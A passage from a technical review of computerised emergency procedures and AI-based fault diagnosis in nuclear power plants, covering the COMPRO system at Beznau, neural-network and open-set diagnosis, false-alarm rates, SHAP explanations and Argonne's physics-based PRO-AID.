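When changing power, operators rated their own performance at about 70 out of 100 with COPMA-II and 51 with paper procedures, although they made no fewer errors with COPMA-II. A system that makes people more confident but not more accurate may lead them to rely on it too much.

### COMPRO at Beznau

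Beznau, a Swiss plant with two pressurised water reactors, was the first to fully use COMPRO, Westinghouse's Computerized Procedure system, for emergency procedures. NS Energy reports that the plant's operators had trained with it on a simulator since 1997 and that the Swiss regulator approved it for the main control room in 2000.

COMPRO keeps the two-column layout of the paper procedures. It reads the plant data, checks whether each step's condition holds, and displays the evidence. If the condition does not hold, the contingency column appears. Meanwhile, it monitors the critical safety functions and any steps that apply continuously. The shift supervisor decides when to move on and can go to any step in any procedure. COMPRO does not operate equipment, so the supervisor must ask the operators at the control board to do so.

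Emilie Roth and John O'Hara studied five Beznau crews in 1997, during the crews' first week of full simulator training with the system. Their report, the NRC's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002), draws on observation and interviews and does not measure performance. The crews handled the simulated accidents well and liked the system. Supervisors no longer had to ask the board operators for each reading, which left the operators free to watch the plant.

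In three cases, however, COMPRO gave misleading information or recommended the wrong action.

During a simulated steam line break, the system kept reporting that the plant did not meet the conditions for stopping emergency injection. One condition was that a reading should be "stable or increasing", and it was falling slightly, but only because the plant was cooling down. The crew went through the same loop of steps twice. Then the shift engineer, who advises the supervisor, checked the other displays and concluded that they could stop injection. The crew discussed this, checked again, and stopped it.

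The second case concerned the plant's cooling rate, which was limited to 55 degrees an hour. COMPRO calculated the rate over the previous hour, found it acceptable, and recommended releasing steam to cool the plant further. The board operators looked at the recent trend, which was above 60 degrees an hour, and objected.

An invented example shows why the hourly figure was misleading. Suppose the temperature has been steady for 40 minutes and has then fallen at 66 degrees an hour for 20 minutes. The drop over the last hour is only 22 degrees, well within the 55-degree limit. At that rate, the drop will reach the limit in another 30 minutes. If the crew follows the recommendation and the rate rises to 99 degrees an hour, it will reach the limit in 20 minutes.

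In the third case, an instrument measuring reactor power had failed and was reading high. COMPRO directed the supervisor to the procedure for a reactor that is still producing nuclear power after a trip. The supervisor may not have noticed the change, because a button for switching procedures had replaced the usual one for the next step. The crew realised the mistake when the new procedure called for emergency boron, which absorbs neutrons and stops fission. The screen had marked the data as poor quality, but the supervisor apparently missed this.

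All three crews recovered. In two of the cases, the board operators or the shift engineer caught the problem, not the supervisor using COMPRO. The training instructor told Roth and O'Hara that some other crews had followed the recommendation to cool the plant faster, which the instructor considered wrong. The system was still being corrected and the accidents were deliberately simple, so these cases don't show how often either COMPRO or the crews would make mistakes.

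The division of work also created a new way for the supervisor to miss a fault. In another simulated steam line break, the board operators saw the alarms and closed the right valves before COMPRO reached the step that would have revealed the break. They didn't tell the supervisor, who found everything normal on the screen and never learned that a pipe had broken.

Beznau's operating rules provide checks on COMPRO. According to NS Energy, each procedure has fewer than ten "key steps", including those that send the crew to a different procedure, and the crew confirms them on conventional instruments. An engineer-on-call, who usually arrives within 15 minutes, assesses the plant mainly from conventional instruments and decides independently which procedure applies. If the results disagree with COMPRO, the crew switches to paper procedures.

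Checking key steps could have exposed the failed power instrument. It would have been less useful in the other two cases, where the readings were correct but COMPRO misinterpreted them. The engineer's separate judgement is the better protection against that kind of error.

Switching to paper may become harder over time. All five crews switched smoothly when the instructors turned the computers off, but this happened early in a simple accident, and the crews had years of practice with paper. Roth and O'Hara questioned whether operators trained mainly on the computer would do as well.

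### Why this kind of expert system lasted

A program based on procedures does not need a separate argument that its knowledge is right, because plant staff already write, review and approve the procedures. When they revise a step, programmers can revise the matching rule. COMPRO's designers kept the paper version's wording, even though operators found the text too long, partly because changing the content might have raised regulatory questions.

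The documents also contain exceptions that a developer might miss, such as the Browns Ferry instruction to lower the water level when the control rods fail.

The drawback is that the program reproduces every gap in the procedure, such as the missing steps for finding a leak in the emergencies that Roth and colleagues studied. The steam line break at Beznau was similar, because a crew following the paper procedure literally would have gone through the same loop.

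Turning the text into rules can also add gaps. An operator reading "stable or increasing" on paper can allow for the cooldown without thinking of it as an exception, whereas a programmer has to foresee it. Roth and O'Hara suggest leaving such steps to the operator or testing the programmed version extensively. COMPRO already had some "no evaluation" steps, which it highlighted without judging whether their conditions held. Leaving steps unevaluated makes the copy less complete, but it avoids giving a definite answer to a question the procedure left open.

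Procedure writers and programmers can each leave these decisions to the other. IEEE's *Guide for Human Factors Applications of Computerized Operating Procedure Systems (COPS)* (2022) covers the design and use of these systems, but generally not the technical content of the procedures. That division is sensible when the content is a pump or a pressure limit. But the meaning of "stable" is a matter of both system design and technical content, so the procedure writers need to approve the programmer's definition as well as their own text.

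### From displaying a step to carrying it out

Standards divide computerised procedures into three types, summarised in *Current Human Reliability Analysis Methods Applied to Computerized Procedures* (Boring and Gertman, 2012). The last two columns of the table below show how these definitions apply to the systems described above.

| Type | What it adds | Who confirms and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
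| 1 | An electronic copy of the text | The crew reads the instruments, judges each step and operates the equipment | COPMA-II used only as a display |
| 2 | Plant readings within the procedure | At Beznau, the system evaluates most steps, the supervisor confirms them and the board operators act | COMPRO |
| 3 | Controls within the procedure | The user can confirm a step and operate the equipment from the same screen | COPMA-II with its "execute" button |

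Each type reduces some errors and introduces others. Boring and Gertman expect operators to skip fewer steps with most computerised designs. But the hardware or software can fail, and operators may become less vigilant while the system acts automatically. When they wrote, none of the methods commonly used in the United States to estimate human error had been designed for computerised procedures.

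France's N4 reactors use a system that diagnoses the plant's condition as it changes and rearranges the response, rather than only presenting steps in a fixed order. The utility, Électricité de France, found that its existing methods for analysing human error assumed too orderly a sequence of events, and developed a new method.

US plants were slower to adopt computerised procedures. Boring and Gertman reported in 2012 that none had them in its main control room, although designers were including them in new plants. The NRC had published its review guidance in 2000, in *Computer-Based Procedure Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues). In *Computerization of Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Operating Procedures*, O'Hara, Higgins and Stubler acknowledge that there was too little evidence on some aspects to support any guidance.

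Researchers are now trying to automate more of the work. *AutoGraph* (2025), from Tsinghua University and China's National Key Laboratory of Human Factors Engineering, describes software that records how operators use a digital control room and where each control appears on the screen. The software stores this information in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, which it uses to convert a written step into a series of actions on the interface. It can then carry out the procedure with minimal input from an operator.

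Engineers could still check this conversion line by line and approve it if the software produced it in advance. If the software converted steps during an accident, the crew would have to check them while also controlling the plant.

*NuHF Claw* (2026) describes a framework that adds automatic diagnosis. A neural network reads 33 measurements from a simulator of the HTR-PM, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, and identifies the event that started the transient. Its diagnosis triggers a group of software agents, one of which uses AutoGraph to match the procedure to the control room's screens. The paper argues that this eliminates the errors people make in diagnosing faults by hand, but it replaces them with the network's errors and brings back the weakness of event-based response. Checking the procedure's text would not reveal a wrong diagnosis, because the text could be correct for a different accident.

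At Beznau, a recommendation to cool the plant had to pass from the supervisor to the board operators before anyone opened a valve, and the board operators refused to act on it. If a system lets the supervisor open the valve from the procedure screen, or opens it automatically, the plant needs another way to get that second opinion.

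## Neural networks that diagnose reactor faults

The neural network in *NuHF Claw* continues a line of research that began at the University of Tennessee in 1988. These networks learn from labelled examples rather than a specialist's rules, but people still have to produce the examples, choose the list of faults, and decide what should happen when a fault isn't on the list.

### Six disturbances in a steam generator

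*Neural Networks and Their Potential Application in Nuclear Power Plants* (Uhrig, 1989) describes the Tennessee group's first diagnostic test. The researchers simulated a single steam generator and disturbed it in six ways: raising or lowering the temperature of the incoming primary coolant by 10 °F, raising or lowering the feedwater temperature by 10 °F, and opening or closing a valve by 10 per cent.

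For each disturbance, the network took in two coolant temperatures, the water level and the steam pressure, each sampled ten times at ten-second intervals. These 40 numbers went to the 40 elements of the input layer, which was followed by a middle layer of 12 elements and an output layer of three. Each disturbance had a three-digit binary code, and training adjusted the weights until the outputs matched the codes.

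After 500 training cycles the network could tell the six disturbances apart, even with random noise 90 per cent as large as the signal. Other runs, which Uhrig summarised later that year, used two to four sensors and up to 1,500 cycles. Errors fell with more sensors, more training or less noise.

The noisy test records were the six training records with noise added, so the test measured how well the network tolerated noise, not whether it could recognise a new transient such as a 5 °F change. If every element was connected to every element in the next layer, the network had 516 weights to fit to six examples, more than enough to memorise them.

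The next test used the training simulator at Watts Bar, a plant in Tennessee. Uhrig reports in *Use of Neural Networks in the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* that the researchers reduced 80 plant variables to 27 and trained a network on seven accidents. Two were losses of coolant, one from the hot side of the primary system and one from the cold side. The others were a steam line break, a feedwater line break, a total loss of outside power, the ejection of a control rod, and a leaking steam generator tube. The network identified all seven within two minutes, but only two before the plant shut down.

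*Nuclear Power Plant Status Diagnostics Using an Artificial Neural Network* (Bartlett and Uhrig, 1992) covered the same seven accidents plus normal operation, reported good results and called for more work. A network that takes two minutes to diagnose a fault would have been little help to the 1982 simulator crews when their radiation alarm revealed the burst tube. It could have saved them time when the alarm failed, provided it could diagnose the fault without the alarm.

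### Where the examples come from

Developers still get most of their accident data from simulators. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) used simulations of a CPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor. Each 15-minute run began with 40 seconds of steady operation at full power, followed by a fault. The faults were a loss of coolant, a steam line break and a burst steam generator tube, each simulated with 20 break sizes.

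The 17,200 samples per accident came from only 20 runs, each sampled once a second for the 860 seconds after the fault. Neighbouring samples in a run are nearly identical. If developers shuffle all the samples before setting some aside for testing, the test data will closely resemble the training data, and high accuracy will be weak evidence that the network can handle a new size of break. Holding back whole runs is a fairer test. Even that would not show whether the network can diagnose a fault at half power, because every run started at full power.

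### From scores to a diagnosis

Most recent networks have one output for each fault on the list. Each output is a score, *s*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)*

Suppose a network covers three faults and produces scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1:

| Fault | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe break inside containment | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66% |
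| Burst steam generator tube | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Steam line break | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% |

During training, the developers know the true fault, and they measure the error by the cross-entropy loss:

*loss = −ln p(true fault)*

The loss is 0.42 if the true fault is the broken pipe, 1.42 if it is the burst tube, and 2.32 if it is the steam line break. The training procedure works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the loss, then changes all the weights slightly to reduce the loss. If the true fault is the burst tube, the changes push its score up with a strength of 0.76 (1 minus its probability) and push the other two down with strengths of 0.66 and 0.10. Over thousands of examples, the network's probabilities move towards the right answers.

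Suppose the relief valve is stuck open, a fault that isn't on the list. The three probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, so the network still gives a pipe break 66 per cent. Softmax uses only the differences between scores, so scores of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9 would give the same percentages, even if such low scores meant that none of the three faults fitted.

The percentage can also be much higher when readings go beyond the range of the training data, because scores often grow there. Scores of 20, 10 and 1, for example, would give the pipe break more than 99.99 per cent. In *Neural Networks and their Application to Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis*, Reifman (1997) surveyed 34 publications and warned that a network of the usual type might give a confident wrong answer for a transient it had not been trained on.

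Rule bases have a version of the same problem. In the DISKET example, a program that always chose the closest fingerprint would also misdiagnose the stuck valve. But a rule base can return no diagnosis when none of its rules' conditions hold. A plain softmax network always returns one, so its developers have to add a way for it to return none.

### Networks that can decline to answer

As early as 1994, Bartal, Lin and Uhrig argued in *Nuclear power plants transient diagnostics using LVQ* that a diagnostic network should classify a new kind of transient as "don't know". They pointed out that the most popular type of network had no measure of how far new readings were from its training data.

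A year later, in *Nuclear Power Plant Transient Diagnostics Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) tested a probabilistic neural network on simulator data for San Onofre Unit 1, in California. This type of network stores its training examples and scores each fault by how close its examples are to the new readings, and it outputs "don't know" if no example is close enough.

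*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026), a study of machine bearings, uses two limits on distance. The program rejects an input if it is more than three standard deviations from the nearest known fault. It also rejects the input if the distance to the nearest fault is more than 0.3 times the distance to the second nearest. With invented distances, measured in standard deviations, the limits work like this:

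| Distance to nearest fault | Distance to second nearest | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.2 | accept the nearest fault |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | unknown: two faults fit nearly as well |
| 4 | 20 | 0.2 | unknown: too far from every fault |

Tighter limits catch more of the unfamiliar faults but also reject more of the familiar ones. DISKET's developers would face the same trade-off when setting a minimum number of matches.

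In *Towards Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Reactor Coolant Pumps under Unknown Fault Conditions*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of withholding a diagnosis when a pump's condition is unknown. They converted vibration signals into images, either of the shaft's path alone or of the path together with recurrence plots, which show when a signal returns to an earlier value. One set of signals came from a simulation with four known conditions (normal running and three faults) and three unknown ones, and the other from a laboratory test rig with three known conditions and one unknown.

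The simplest method rejects an input when the highest softmax probability is below a threshold. OpenMax adjusts the scores according to the distance from a typical example of each condition. The researchers' own method trains a small network for each known condition to reconstruct data of that kind, and tends to reject inputs that none of the networks reconstructs well. The results below are percentages of correct answers, counting the rejection of an unknown fault as correct:

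| Method | Simulation, path only | Simulation, both images | Test rig, path only | Test rig, both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 77 | 76 | 86 | 80 |
| OpenMax | 68 | 92 | 92 | 97 |
| Reconstruction | 86 | 99.7 | 97 | 99 |

The extra images helped the other two methods but made the softmax threshold less accurate. In the simulation, the best threshold was 0.76 for path images alone and 0.55 for both types, so the 66 per cent in the earlier example would lead to a rejection with path images alone but a diagnosis with both.

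The 99.7 per cent result calls for some caution, because the unknown faults used for tuning and testing were closely related. Kim and colleagues tuned their settings on angular misalignment and an instability called oil whirl. The unknown faults in the final simulation test were a combined misalignment and two mixtures of oil whirl with unbalance. The test rig provides better evidence, because there they tuned on oil whirl and tested on rubbing, but they used no data from a pump in a working plant.

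In *Optimization and range expansion of IRIS reactor accident diagnosis model*, Bai and Peng (2025) used simulated data from IRIS, a small reactor design, to diagnose accidents affecting the whole plant. Their neural network carries information forward from one moment to the next. It was 96.8 per cent accurate when the data contained errors in both values and timing. A version that divided cases by the shutdown signal was 96.1 per cent accurate with 5 per cent noise. When the researchers treated losses of coolant and losses of coolant flow as unknown accidents, accuracy was 98.5 per cent.

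An overall figure like that can hide poor performance on unknown accidents. If a tenth of the test cases were unknown accidents and all the errors were among them, the network would have missed 15 per cent of them. Developers should report both the share of unfamiliar faults that the network rejects and the share of familiar faults that it rejects by mistake.

In *基于 L-D 对抗神经网络框架的热工系统开放集事故诊断研究*, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their method on simulated AP1000 accidents and on faults in a physical test rig for heating and cooling systems. It recognised unknown faults 5 to 15 per cent better than older methods, including OpenMax.

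In all these tests, researchers had to choose the "unknown" faults from those they already knew. A fault that nobody has considered may produce readings very close to those of a familiar one, at least at first. While the readings are that close, no distance limit will detect the new fault, and a rule base will also misidentify it as the familiar one.

### From one plant to another

*A Fault Diagnosis Framework for Pressurized Water Reactor Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) tests whether a neural network trained on one reactor design can diagnose faults in another. The researchers trained the network on a simulated plant with three coolant loops and tested it on a simulated AP1000. It had to distinguish normal operation from four faults: loss of coolant, a steam line break, and a burst tube in each of two steam generators. An existing method for adapting networks to new data reached 72.5 per cent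 accuracy, and the researchers' improved version reached 80.5 per cent.

Normal operation accounted for half of that score. The improved network correctly labelled 86.5 per cent of normal samples but 74.5 per cent of accidents on average. It did worst on a burst tube in the second steam generator, where it labelled 68 per cent of samples correctly.

Moving to a real plant could be easier or harder than moving between simulated reactors. A plant resembles its own simulator much more than a three-loop reactor resembles an AP1000. But the same simulation software produced both sets of data, so the test left out faulty instruments, worn equipment and the effects of errors in the simulation. The adaptation method also relies on unlabelled data from the second plant, including its accidents, and a real plant can provide years of normal readings but few, if any, from accidents.

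Some older evidence comes from real plants, though for an easier task. Tennessee researchers trained a network on about 60 weekly measurements from Sequoyah Unit 1 to calculate its heat rate, a measure of efficiency. Uhrig reports that the network's results were usually within 0.1 per cent of the measured values for Unit 1 and within 0.5 per cent for Unit 2, so the error was several times larger on a very similar but not identical unit.

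Physical knowledge can narrow the gap. For the AP1000 test, the researchers used a map of which plant quantities raise or lower which others to choose 19 readings out of 87 or more. Developers can also build physics into the training. If a network estimates flows and levels as well as naming a fault, they can add a penalty for estimates that break a physical law:

*total loss = −ln p(true fault) + λr²*

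Here *r* might be the amount of water entering a tank, minus the amount leaving, minus the change in the amount stored, which should come to zero. λ sets how heavily a mismatch counts. The penalty makes the network less likely to fit quirks of the training data that make no physical sense, but it does not add missing faults to the list. Some other programs diagnose faults directly from such balances, without training on examples.

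Rules also depend on the plant, but a rule such as "if pressure falls and the pressuriser level rises, coolant is escaping from the top of the pressuriser" would apply to many pressurised water reactors. An engineer can see which parts of a rule are specific to one plant, but this is hard to see in a network's weights.

*Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025), a study of cyberattacks on the research reactor PUR-1, notes that demonstrations on imperfect, noisy data from real nuclear facilities have been limited, and expects widespread use to be years away. Anomaly detection during steady operation is more promising. In *Subspace-Driven Learning for Anomaly Detection in Process Transients*, Yun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that plant monitoring centres are already adopting programs that detect anomalies, and expect these programs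 to work well at stable full power, because plants usually run that way and there is plenty of data.

### False alarms and 25 years of river water

*What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 detectors on real records from Blayais, a French plant with four reactors. The plant filters its cooling water, and decaying leaves from two rivers can clog the filters badly enough to trip a reactor. The records run from 1996 to 2021 and contain 13 measurements taken every hour, including river flow, wind speed and the pressure difference across the filters. Clogging of this kind caused 20 trips in that period, in six clusters.

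The detectors learned the usual patterns from the first quarter of the record, without labels, and gave high scores to anything different. They did not diagnose faults. Most found two obvious clusters of trips, but few found three more isolated ones.

Many detectors also raised the same false alarms. Two of these coincided with planned shutdowns of reactor 1, in July 2012 and July 2013. Another came in March 2007, when high river flow and a strong tide made clogging likely. Parrino and colleagues suggest that staff may have prevented a trip by acting early, in which case the warning was reasonable. EDF, the French utility that owns the plant, had not put any of the 29 methods into operation.

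A few rules could have helped. Earlier studies of the site had shown that high river flow brings the leaves to the plant and that low water during strong tides carries them into the intake. An engineer could write this as a rule and add another to suppress alarms during planned shutdowns. EDF's researchers wanted general detectors to avoid writing separate rules for every plant. Nobody has shown on these records that the rules would have worked better, but they would at least have distinguished clogging from a shutdown.

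False alarms matter because a detector makes many checks. One that runs every hour makes 8,760 checks a year, so a false alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 88 false alarms. Over the 223,000 hours recorded at Blayais, it would produce about 2,230. Even if the detector caught all 20 trips, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. The rate would have to be about 0.01 per cent to produce only one false alarm a year.

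Checking more often produces more false alarms. A detector that runs every second with a 1 per cent false alarm rate gives 864 false alarms a day. *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (2025), a study of falsified reactor signals, warns that too many false alarms contribute to alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms. The network for the AP1000 labelled 13.5 per cent of normal samples as accidents, and each sample covered 37 minutes, so it would raise about five false alarms a day if it ran continuously. It would be more useful after another alarm had shown that something was wrong.

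Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the 88 false alarms a year to about one if errors in successive hours were independent, but they usually aren't. A planned shutdown, for example, makes the readings look unusual for much longer than two hours. Combining detectors has the same weakness. The average of all 29 at Blayais ranked in the top six, but averaging can't remove a false alarm that most of the detectors share.

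A rule that wrongly raises an alarm in 1 per cent of hourly checks also gives 88 false alarms a year, but its trace makes it easier to find the cause of each one.

### Noise, failed sensors and changes to the plant

Most of the papers in Reifman's survey tested networks with random noise and concluded that they could still classify transients when the noise was 10 per cent. One reason is that a network combines many readings, so random errors partly cancel out. Averaging ten independent samples, for example, reduces the noise to less than a third. A rule that compares a single reading with a threshold can flicker on and off, as in the invented example from the emergency procedures, unless the programmer averages the reading first.

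A failed sensor is harder to handle because its errors don't cancel. In *Application of Neural Networks to a Connectionist Expert System for Transient Identification*, Cheon and Chang (1993) reported that their network could identify transients despite failed sensors. In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) still listed faulty instruments, unfamiliar scenarios, and differences between simulators and plants among the barriers to using such models in plants. A network can make up for a lost reading if other sensors provide the same information, but that depends on which sensor fails and how.

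Simultaneous faults are also difficult to diagnose, because a network that classifies transients normally needs examples of each combination. With 30 possible faults, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. *Approach to diagnosing multiple abnormal events with single-event training data*, by Shin, Cho and colleagues, notes that most studies consider only single events, and looks for a way to diagnose several at once without simulating every combination. In a rule base, the rules for two faults can both fire, provided neither fault hides the other's symptoms.

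A trained model may perform poorly after a plant's operating conditions change, according to *Model-Based Deep Transfer Learning Method to Fault Detection and Diagnosis* by Yao, Ge and colleagues. Training a network to recognise a new fault usually means changing its structure and retraining it from scratch, according to Reifman. Developers then have to repeat the tests for all the old faults, whereas adding a rule to an expert system usually affects less of the program.

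Some networks, including the type that Bartal and colleagues used, can store a new example alongside the old ones without full retraining. At Blayais, ten of the 29 detectors could keep updating themselves. The best detector was one of these, but the typical self-updating detector did worse than the typical fixed one. If a filter clogs over several weeks, a self-updating detector may also come to treat the clogged state as normal.

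### What SHAP computes

A crew that receives a diagnosis will want to know what it rests on. For a network, the commonest answer is a feature-attribution method, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. SHAP, the best known, takes its formula from game theory, where it divides a joint payment fairly among players:

*φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

Here *n* is the number of readings, and *S* is any group of readings that leaves out reading *i*. The term *v(S)* is the network's output when the readings in *S* have their real values and the rest have typical values. SHAP calculates how much the output changes when reading *i* is added to each group, then takes a weighted average of these changes.

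In the first example of a learned model, a network gave 0.94 for "relief valve stuck open" from falling pressure and a rising level. Suppose its output is 0.10 with typical values for both readings, 0.30 with only the real pressure, and 0.50 with only the real level. Then:

*pressure: [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.94 − 0.50)] / 2 = 0.32*

*level: [(0.50 − 0.10) + (0.94 − 0.30)] / 2 = 0.52*

The two values add up to 0.84, the difference between 0.94 and 0.10. A display could then show the crew that the level contributed more than the pressure.

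But this depends on which values count as typical. Suppose the first set came from a mixture of accidents, and the developer now uses values from normal full-power operation instead. The output might then be 0.02 with neither real reading, 0.62 with only the real pressure and 0.12 with only the real level. SHAP gives the pressure 0.71 and the level 0.21, which reverses their order even though the network, the readings and the diagnosis haven't changed.

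SHAP explains a network's output after the fact. It describes how the output responds to changes in the inputs, but not the steps inside the network. Two networks with quite different weights would get identical SHAP values if they always gave the same outputs. Some of the test inputs may also be physically impossible, because they combine real readings from an accident with typical readings from another state. SHAP also assigns credit to the readings in the same way whether the network's answer is right or wrong. If the network gives a pipe break 66 per cent when the relief valve is stuck, SHAP will show which readings favoured the pipe break, but not that the stuck valve was missing from the network's list of possible faults.

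With a reasoning trace, anyone can change a rule's factor and work out by hand how that affects the advice, as with the panel light in the stuck-valve example, but SHAP values don't allow this check.

Attribution can still be useful, because if it gives one doubtful gauge most of the credit for a diagnosis, the crew knows which gauge to check. Researchers can also test the method on artificial signals. *CS-SHAP* (2025) used signals in which one component occurred only in the first fault and another only in the second. A good attribution should count each component for its own fault and against the others. Analysing the signals by frequency showed this pattern much more clearly than analysing them moment by moment.

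Calculating SHAP values can be slow, because the number of groups of readings doubles with each added reading. The 19 readings in the AP1000 test would give 524,288 groups. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, use a number of groups that grows only in proportion to the number of readings, which makes explanations during operation more practical. SHEP approximates SHAP, so its explanations are one step further from the network's own calculation.

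A network that stores its examples can be explained more directly. Bartal and colleagues suggested that closeness to past cases could itself explain a classification. The program could list the simulated transients most similar to the current one. Because the network uses those similarities to classify the transient, the list would be part of the calculation. An engineer would still have to judge whether those similarities mattered.

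### Rules and networks together

A direct comparison of neural networks and expert systems would settle some of these arguments. Cheon and Chang discussed several advantages of networks over conventional rule bases, but their case studies tested only the network. Reifman's survey describes networks working with expert systems but reports no comparison between them. The AP1000 and coolant pump studies compared learned methods only with one another. A network's 96.8 per cent on simulated accidents can't be compared with the faster responses of one crew using EOPTS, because the tests measured different things.

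A fair comparison would test a rule-based system and a neural network on the same transients, including some that neither system's developers had seen, and would allow both to give no diagnosis. The rule writers would also need as much time to improve their program as the network's developers had for training.

Rules are easier to read than neural networks, but this advantage shrinks as the rule base grows. The 601 rules in the later version of EOPTS make 180,300 pairs that could interact. A trace with dozens of fired rules may be exact but take too long to read in an emergency. Engineers therefore have to rely heavily on test results for a large rule base, as they do for a network. When a test fails, though, they can use the trace to find particular rules to correct.

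Some developers have combined neural networks with expert systems. Ohga and Seki (1993) used a network to recognise an abnormal event from the changing pattern of continuous readings, such as pressure. An expert system then checked the diagnosis against on-off signals about the plant's condition. Reifman and colleagues used an expert system to suggest possible faults, then networks to choose among them. In both designs, people can inspect the expert system's rules but not the reasons for the network's output.

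Cho and Lee designed a display that gives the crew several candidate diagnoses, each with a confidence level and the readings that contributed to it. The display also shows whether any instruments seem faulty and whether the plant meets the written conditions for entering the matching procedure. They describe the design but do not report a trial with operators.

EOPTS used rules like this check on entry conditions, which doesn't depend on the network being right. If a display like this showed 66 per cent for a pipe break inside the containment while the containment pressure was normal, the crew would see that the procedure's entry conditions were not met and would have a reason to look at the relief valve.

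## Diagnosis from physical laws: PRO-AID and the Idaho operator support system

PRO-AID, a program developed at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, diagnoses faults using physical laws that a healthy plant has to obey. Water that enters a pipe must leave it or build up inside, and heat that leaves one stream must go somewhere. If the readings break one of these laws, either some equipment has failed or an instrument is wrong. The program does not need a specialist to describe each fault, as an expert system usually does, or examples of each fault, as a neural network does.

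PRO-AID grew out of PRODIAG, a diagnostic system based on first principles that Reifman and Wei proposed in *PRODIAG* (1999). Argonne worked on PRODIAG with the research arm of the utility Commonwealth Edison, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Diagnostic and Advisory Systems*. PRODIAG reasoned about directions of change rather than exact values. For example, if the level in a tank falls while the flow into it stays the same, more water must be leaving. The program then looks up which kinds of component can increase a flow and finds one on the outlet line using the piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of how a plant's pipes, pumps, valves and instruments connect.

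Only the diagram is specific to the plant, so engineers could move PRODIAG to another plant without rewriting its rules. EOPTS needed new rules wherever the emergency procedures differed.

### Two balances and a cracked tube

PRO-AID works with numbers. In this invented example, cool water flows through the tubes of a heat exchanger, and hotter water flows around them inside a shell. The meter at the tube inlet reads 100 kg/s and the one at the outlet reads 94. The difference between the two sides of a balance is called a residual:

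*r = flow in − flow out = 100 − 94 = 6 kg/s*

Either meter could be wrong, or water could be leaking from a tube or from the pipe at either end. A second balance, for the shell, helps to tell these faults apart. If 50 kg/s enters the shell and 56 kg/s leaves, the missing water has entered the shell, and a cracked tube explains both residuals. If 50 kg/s enters and 50 kg/s leaves, the tubes are probably intact.

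In that case, a heat balance can narrow the search further. Suppose the shell water cools by 40 °C and the tube water warms by 20 °C. The flow through the tubes must then be 50 × 40 / 20 = 100 kg/s. This calculated value is a virtual sensor, which stands in for an instrument the plant doesn't have. The calculated flow matches the inlet meter's reading, so the problem lies further along.

| Fault | Tube flow: in and out | Shell flow: in and out | Inlet meter and virtual sensor |
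|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked tube | differ | differ | usually differ |
| Inlet meter reads high | differ | agree | differ |
| Leak between inlet meter and tubes | differ | agree | differ |
| Outlet meter reads low | differ | agree | agree |
| Leak between tubes and outlet meter | differ | agree | agree |

The last two faults look identical, and someone would have to inspect the pipe or install another meter to tell them apart.

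These patterns resemble DISKET's fingerprints, but they follow from the equations and the diagram, so no specialist has to supply them. The equations also give the reason for each rule, which the JOYO network lacked. An unanticipated kind of fault will still upset the balances around the faulty component, provided it changes a flow, pressure or temperature that the program can check.

Meters are never exact, so PRO-AID applies a statistical test before treating a residual as real. A simplified version shows what this costs. If the noise in a residual has standard deviation σ and the true imbalance is δ, the number of independent samples needed to make the average stand *k* standard errors from zero is

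*n = (kσ / δ)²*

With *k* = 4 and σ = 2 kg/s, it takes two samples to detect an imbalance of 6 kg/s and 64 to detect an imbalance of 1 kg/s. Virtual sensors combine the errors of several instruments. If using a virtual sensor doubles σ, the 1 kg/s imbalance takes 256 samples to detect.

### Feedwater heaters in a working plant

Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues (2022), in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, applied PRO-AID to data from the high-pressure feedwater system of a working pressurised water reactor. This system warms water on its way to the steam generators, and its main components are four heaters, three feed pumps and three drain pumps. The researchers fitted their equations to readings taken while the plant was starting up, between 40 and 100 per cent power. PRO-AID therefore learns from data how this particular plant behaves when healthy.

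Soon after the plant reached full power, heat transfer in the two heaters nearest the steam generators fell below the predicted level. The program gave two possible explanations, that both heaters had become less effective, perhaps because deposits had formed on their surfaces, or that the meter for the total feedwater flow was wrong. The plant's operator confirmed that the heaters were behaving abnormally, a finding Nguyen and colleagues call double-blind, but nobody had established the cause.

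Nguyen and colleagues thought deposits were more likely. A meter was unlikely to drift that much over 17 days and then settle, and a chemical treatment before the shutdown had been meant to dissolve old deposits, so new ones might have been forming. Engineers who knew the plant's recent history had to supply this reasoning, which did not come from the balances.

The plant had too few sensors for a complete diagnosis. The researchers used virtual sensors to model the two heaters nearest the steam generators, but they could not model the other two heaters or any of the feed pumps. Each drain pump had only one residual, which could reveal a fault but not whether it was in the pump or one of its three sensors.

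Many faults looked alike even in the two heaters that Nguyen and colleagues could model. Of the 19 possible faults they list in these heaters and the related sensors, only seven have a unique pattern. One is a wrong temperature reading at a heater's inlet, which can be recognized because both heaters receive water from the same pipe and their inlet temperatures should match. When the researchers added 3 °C to one of these readings, the program identified the sensor, but when they added 3 °C to the reading at the outlet instead, it could only narrow the cause to three possible faults.

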